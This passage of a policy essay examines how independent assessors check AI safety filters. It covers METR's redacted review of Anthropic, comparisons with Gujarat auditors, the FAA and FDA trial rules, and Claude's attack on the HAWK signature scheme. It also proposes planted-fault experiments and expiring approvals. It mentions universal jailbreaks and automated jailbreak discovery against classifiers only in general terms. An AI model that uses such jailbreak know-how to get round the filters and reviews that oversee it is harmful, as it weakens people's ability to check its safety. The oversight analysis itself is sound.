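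METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training and computing. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to list the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

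After the chair of the House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined on December 4 to give the committee the missing material, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive and potentially useful to other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Commercial secrecy is a fair reason not to publish the material, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a public body that could read it in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

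### Independence, access and published reasons

People often treat independence, access and publication as a single quality, but the cases so far combine them in different ways.

| Assessor | Independence from the company | Access | Who could check the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old system | Low: the plant hired and paid them | Plant visits | The regulator, which seldom did |
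| Gujarat auditors, new system | High: random assignment and central pay | Plant visits | Colleges that re-measured some readings |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Low: Boeing paid and supervised them | Very deep | The FAA, where it knew what to ask |
| METR, May 2026 | Outside group, but Anthropic could veto its review | Some unpublished material | Anyone, for the main objections |
| METR, November 2026 | Outside group, but Anthropic could redact its findings | Very deep | Anthropic and METR, for most of the key evidence |

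Gujarat's auditors all had about the same access, and neither system relied on publishing their reasoning. Changing their incentives and re-checking their work was enough to make the reports much more truthful. This is good evidence that independence can matter a great deal when an assessor's main temptation is to hide something easy to measure.

Independence matters less when the problem is that nobody has noticed a fault. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic's staff had the access they needed to find the gap, but an outsider with the same access might have found it by looking in a different place. The company's report also includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. Claude has about as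 little independence from Anthropic as a reviewer could have, but its review could still be useful if it points to errors that people can confirm.

Independence matters most when the verdict is favourable. When the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, OpenAI could reproduce them, so the institute's motives made no difference. But if a reviewer says a filter is strong or a risk is low, outsiders usually cannot confirm it, so they have to consider whether the reviewer had a reason to be lenient or too little access to find the faults.

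METR's own independence is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR works in a building that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR disclosed the ties itself. Its public criticism shows that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but in all four of these reviews it accepted that the risk was low or very low. An honest reviewer would say this if the risk was low, but a reviewer might also say it to keep its access, so the agreement is weak evidence either way.

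Publishing the reasons avoids much of this dispute. A reader who distrusts METR can still see that a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" cannot establish that a risk is very low. The November findings require much more trust, even though METR had better access and spent more time on them. Cotra (2026) makes a more general case for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an auditor has little to verify a company against. Cotra works for METR but writes in a personal capacity. If the methods are unsettled and an auditor publishes only its verdict, the public has to trust the auditor's method as well as its honesty.

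Some of the terms for independent review have improved. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve its publication, though METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. As recently as October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither. Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced newer terms that give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can no longer veto the team's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*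 (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can still require some redactions.

Boeing's representatives also worked inside the company they assessed. METR's staff are in a better position because Anthropic does not pay them or decide on their promotions. However, if Anthropic redacts something important, METR can disclose the redaction but has no regulator equivalent to the FAA to take the evidence to.

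### An experiment on AI assessors

None of the AI cases compares two kinds of assessor on the same safeguard, so they cannot show how much independence improves the verdict. An experiment modelled on Gujarat could measure this. A public body would gather a large number of developers whose safeguards need assessing anyway. For a random half of the assessments, the developer would choose and pay the assessor as usual. For the other half, the public body would choose the assessor at random and pay them from a central fund. Within each half, it would also randomly assign assessors either ordinary access or access like an employee's.

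Some copies of each safeguard would contain planted faults, and the main result would be the share of faulty copies that assessors passed. The assessors would have to work for real clients, with future business at stake, because assessors who know that a job is only an experiment have no reason to please the developer. The public body could also announce beforehand that it would publish half of the reports in full, and see whether the assessors who wrote those reports missed fewer faults.

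If the effect were as large as in Gujarat, where false reports of compliance fell from 29% to about 6%, roughly 42 faulty copies in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so 84 assessments would cost about $25 million to $50 million. The total would be higher because assessors would also need sound copies, so that they could not assume every filter was faulty. Testing whether independence helps only when assessors also have deep access, as in the invented example of the three reviewers, would add further costs.

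The shortage of assessors would probably be a bigger obstacle than cost. Assessing four safeguards at each of five developers every six months would take 80 assessments over two years, and the few qualified firms would soon learn each developer's habits. But even a smaller trial could change policy. If assessors hired by developers caught nearly as many planted faults as those chosen by lot, a government with a limited budget would do better to spend it on access than on changing who pays.

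## How quickly can each body change its thresholds, and in which direction?

Developers would replace most of the filters in a two-year experiment on assessors before it ended, and the thresholds for judging those filters might also be out of date by then. The table compares how long six instruments took to write and how their owners can change them. It omits licensed assessors because the FRONTIER Act, which would license them, is still a bill.

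| Instrument | Drafting began | Adopted | Revisions | Who can revise it | Must they publish reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Not public | September 2023 | Eight, the latest in July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves | Only a record of the differences |
| EU Code of Practice | September 2024 | July 2025 | Review due at least every two years | AI Office | Only an assessment of whether the Code is adequate |
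| European standard on quality management for AI (prEN 18286) | After the Commission's request in May 2023 | Reached public comment in October 2025 | Normally reviewed within five years of publication | National standards bodies, by vote | No |
| NIST's guide to misuse risk (AI 800-1) | After a presidential order in October 2023 | Not final | Drafts in July 2024 and January 2025 | NIST | No |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal in April 2021 | In force August 2024 | Amended in 2026 | European Parliament and member states, on the Commission's proposal | Yes |
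| NeurIPS checklist | About 2018 | 2019 | Broader version in 2021, open to change every year | Conference organisers | No |

Developers can change their thresholds fastest. All 12 company policies that METR compared in December 2025 include some plan for updates. Anthropic promises to record how each version of its policy differs from the last. It has usually both recorded and explained the changes, but it does not promise to explain them. The EU's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the law firm BCLP.

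### Tightening and loosening

The EU took more than three years to adopt the AI Act but less than nine months to amend it, counting from the Commission's proposal in November 2025. The amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026) just before most of them would have taken effect. It also made the Act stricter. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ninth banned practice, which applies from December 2026 and covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

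Anthropic has also revised its thresholds in both directions. In October 2024, it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI development. In the same revision, it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt as an automatic reason for stronger protections, because it had concluded that the level of ability it originally had in mind did not require them.

The direction of some changes is hard to classify. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its models would not cross the threshold for automated AI research if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend gives little cause to expect the runaway acceleration it worries about. That reasoning is coherent, but on one reading of the earlier text, the change also made the threshold harder to cross, weeks before the company estimated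 that its progress was just short of double the old pace.

A body that can tighten a threshold in a week can usually loosen it just as quickly. Tightening by mistake deprives the public of some of the model's benefit, B, until the regulator corrects the mistake, while loosening by mistake may cause the public a loss, L. If L is much larger than B, the regulator should be able to tighten immediately and explain afterwards, but should have to publish its reasons and wait, perhaps for 60 days, before loosening.

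Anthropic has a weak version of this rule for its safety goals, which it publishes separately from its thresholds. It says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot achieve it.

### HAWK and NIST's signature competition

In cryptography, NIST runs competitions in which a candidate takes years to be accepted but can be eliminated within a day. One of them is for digital signatures, which let a browser check that it has reached the real website. A large quantum computer could break most of the signatures in use today, so in 2022 NIST asked for additional signature schemes that would withstand such an attack.

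Competitors publish their complete designs, which anyone may attack. NIST started with 40 candidates in 2023 and cut them to 14 the next year. The signature scheme HAWK was still in the competition when NIST named the third-round candidates in May 2026. In its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), NIST thanked the wider cryptographic community for helping to analyse the schemes.

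HAWK had by then survived two years of expert review. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a much better attack on it. Claude Mythos Preview had found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

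HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the grid if it could be found efficiently, but they had not established whether HAWK's grid had one that could. Claude found such a symmetry. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker can use it to recover the secret key by solving a standard problem in a grid with about half as many dimensions. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected computation for the attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

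The larger versions of HAWK were still impractical to break, but the scheme failed because keys of each size were much weaker than its designers had stated. Doubling the key size would have restored the strength but removed much of the reason to choose HAWK. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on July 29, according to The Hacker News (2026). They had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic showed it to them.

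HAWK's designers also claimed in its specification that the scheme met additional security requirements without modification. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) separately refuted that claim. The designers had stated both claims precisely enough for outsiders to disprove them.

The main attack is also easy to check, which helped. A sceptic can generate a random key, run the attack on a small version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic's other result that day, an improved attack on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES, would need far too much data for anyone to run, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. So even a clear definition of failure may not settle a dispute quickly if nobody can demonstrate the failure.

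Acceptance under this method is slow. In *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, Mattsson (2026) thought NIST was unlikely to publish final standards from the competition until around 2030, eight years after it asked for candidates. An AI company that retrains its filter every month could not wait that long for approval.

### Why AI filters rarely fail this clearly

If the company promised that its biological-weapons filter would resist a stated kind of attacker for a set number of hours, an outsider could refute that claim just as decisively. Anthropic's first bounty came close to making such a promise, but most developers make vaguer ones that no particular result would refute.

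The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) leaves out key performance indicators, which are measurable targets, and states that the final version will not have them either. It makes the reporting duties more precise instead. This gives the AI Office more information, but no numerical targets to compare it with.

Part of the difficulty comes from differences between cryptography and AI filters. An attacker either recovers a key or does not, but a model's answer about a pathogen can be partly useful. Cryptographers can estimate how many computing steps an attack needs, but the hours needed to break a filter depend on who is trying. HAWK's specification was public and stayed the same while people attacked it, but a company keeps its filter secret and changes it often. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publishing the attack endangered no one, and withdrawing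 the scheme took no product away from paying customers.

AI developers could reduce that last difference. If a company opened each major version of its filter to outside attack before launch, with a stated condition for failure, it could more easily hold the filter back. A few weeks of testing would be much weaker evidence than the two years HAWK had, and even two years was not enough.

Expert hours may also be becoming a less useful unit of measurement. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on October 6, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological classifiers between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but if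 its assessment is even roughly right, a filter that lasts 100 hours against people might last much less time against an automated system, and any standard written in human hours would need revising.

### Two trials, then one

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adjusted its evidentiary threshold for decades, mostly by reinterpreting the phrase "substantial evidence." In 1962 Congress gave the agency authority to require substantial evidence that a drug works. The FDA took this to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to STAT.

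Under the usual rules, requiring a second independent trial cuts a useless drug's chance of passing from about 2.5%, or one in 40, to about one in 1,600. A single trial can offer the same statistical protection if the FDA demands a much stronger result. But a second trial run by different people can expose a mistake in the first one's design, while a bigger trial with the same design would probably repeat it.

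Congress also applied the new requirement to drugs the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review whether these drugs worked. By 1984 the programme had covered 3,443 products. The FDA had found 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective, and 167 cases were still pending.

Nearly a third of the products had therefore failed, and a stricter threshold that applied only to new drugs would have caught none of them. But more than 20 years had passed since the law, and many of these drugs stayed on sale while their reviews were pending. A regulator that tightened its rules for AI filters would have the same problem with models already in use. It could avoid a 20-year backlog by ending old approvals on a set date unless developers met the new threshold.

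Congress made the FDA's two-trial rule optional in 1997 by allowing the agency to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains. By 2020, more than half of the 49 new medicines that came to market had relied on a single pivotal trial, BioPharma Dive reports. In February 2026, Prasad, one of the FDA's most senior officials, and Makary, its commissioner, made one trial with confirmatory evidence the normal standard in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*.

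The new default could be nearly as strict as the old one or much looser, depending on what counts as confirmation. Prasad and Makary list a second well-controlled trial, but also animal models and evidence from other drugs of the same class. FDA staff can still ask for two trials.

The two officials announced the change in a medical journal rather than an official policy document, European Pharmaceutical Review notes. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills accused the agency of choosing standards on "political, personal and scientific whims". Makary had said that updating policy and guidance could take three to six months, RAPS reported. The FDA has since issued revised draft guidance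 that, in the view of the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), lets one trial suffice in more circumstances.

A broad legal phrase therefore lets an expert agency keep up with science without waiting for Congress. It also lets the agency's leaders halve the number of trials it usually requires by publishing an article. Prasad and Makary published their reasons, which people could dispute, but the public had no chance to comment before they announced the new default.

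### Approval before confirmation

The FDA also approves some drugs provisionally. Under accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or better. In principle, the FDA withdraws approval if the trial fails.

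Confirmatory trials for accelerated approvals have often run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 278 accelerated approvals and found that 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those, at least one trial was past its original completion date.

Confirmatory trials of cancer drugs have often failed to show that patients live longer or better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) studied 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. By 2023, the FDA had given full approval to 29 of them, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still waiting after a median of more than six years. Confirmatory trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for only 20 of the 46. The FDA had therefore given some uses full approval based on less direct measures, such as how long a cancer took to grow.

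Even after a drug clearly fails a trial, a regulator can take years to withdraw its approval. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023. By then, Congress had given the FDA the power to require that confirmatory trials be under way before approval, and to withdraw drugs through a faster procedure.

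Provisional approval can still be worthwhile despite these delays, since some of the drugs helped people years earlier than they otherwise would have. The weakness in the FDA's system was that approvals lasted until the agency acted to end them. A provisional approval of an AI filter could instead expire after six months, and the company would then have to restrict access to the model unless it had produced the missing evidence. This would give the company a strong reason to finish the tests on time, and a slow or underfunded regulator would not have to win a dispute before the restriction took effect.

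The regulator would still need a way to handle its own delays. If it received good evidence in the fifth month and had not read it by the sixth, a short automatic extension would be fairer than shutting down the model.

### Expiry dates, triggers and change logs

An expiry date alone would not catch most sudden failures in time. Suppose a universal jailbreak appears at a random moment and, as in the simulations by Clymer and colleagues, risk passes the limit three months later. If officials review the filter every two years, the chance of a review falling within those three months is 3/24, or one in eight. With reviews every six months, the chance is one in two. Reviews every three months would always begin in time, but would take up nearly all of the officials' and assessors' time.

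Regulators therefore also need triggers, meaning events that force a reassessment regardless of schedule. According to the law firm Kennedys, signatories of the EU Code must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a framework's adequacy "has been or will be materially undermined". Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed.

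In both cases the company largely decides whether the trigger has occurred. Anthropic's 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, so reaching it later would also delay the deadline. A better trigger would be something outsiders can observe, such as a jailbreak that two independent teams have reproduced, or a new version of the filter.

Published change logs show the direction of a change better than its speed. When Anthropic completes or changes a safety goal, it keeps the old wording online, along with the target date and the date it set the goal. Its August 2026 risk report has a section on the thresholds it had revised since the previous report. Readers can therefore compare the old and new text without relying on the company's description of a change as "minor".

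Applying the old and new thresholds to the same model and publishing both results would be even more useful. If a filter that lasted 80 hours failed under the old threshold and passed under the new one, readers would know that the threshold had been loosened and which product had benefited. This would add little work, because the developer would already have the test results.

### The objection that rules would change too often

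Frequent threshold changes could make compliance unpredictable. A company might spend a year building a filter to withstand 100 hours of attack, then learn a week before launch that it must withstand 200. Large developers could afford the delay, but a smaller one might run out of money. Investors and customers would also find it harder to judge whether a product would stay on the market.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law SB 53, describes a related dilemma for governments. Acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California responded by leaving the details of risk management to the companies, which can change their thresholds without a change in the law. Congress similarly left "substantial evidence" for the FDA to interpret, but in California the regulated companies adjust the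 details themselves.

A public body could make its changes more predictable without giving up the power to make them. Commentators at artificialintelligenceact.eu proposed that the Commission revise the EU Code on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with the AI Office issuing guidance in between. Emergency updates with immediate effect would be allowed only in rare cases. Two years seems too long for a test's numerical thresholds, given how quickly attacks improve, but it would suit the structure of the Code. The office could review how many hours a mitigation must resist attack every six months and keep the measurement procedure the same, so that companies could track how close they were to the threshold.

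Emergency changes to thresholds would still be disruptive. To prevent misuse, they could lapse after 90 days unless the regulator published its evidence and confirmed them. Companies would still face some uncertainty, but much of it comes from attackers. If someone posts a universal jailbreak the week before a launch, leaving the threshold unchanged makes the requirements more predictable but does not fix the filter that the jailbreak defeats.
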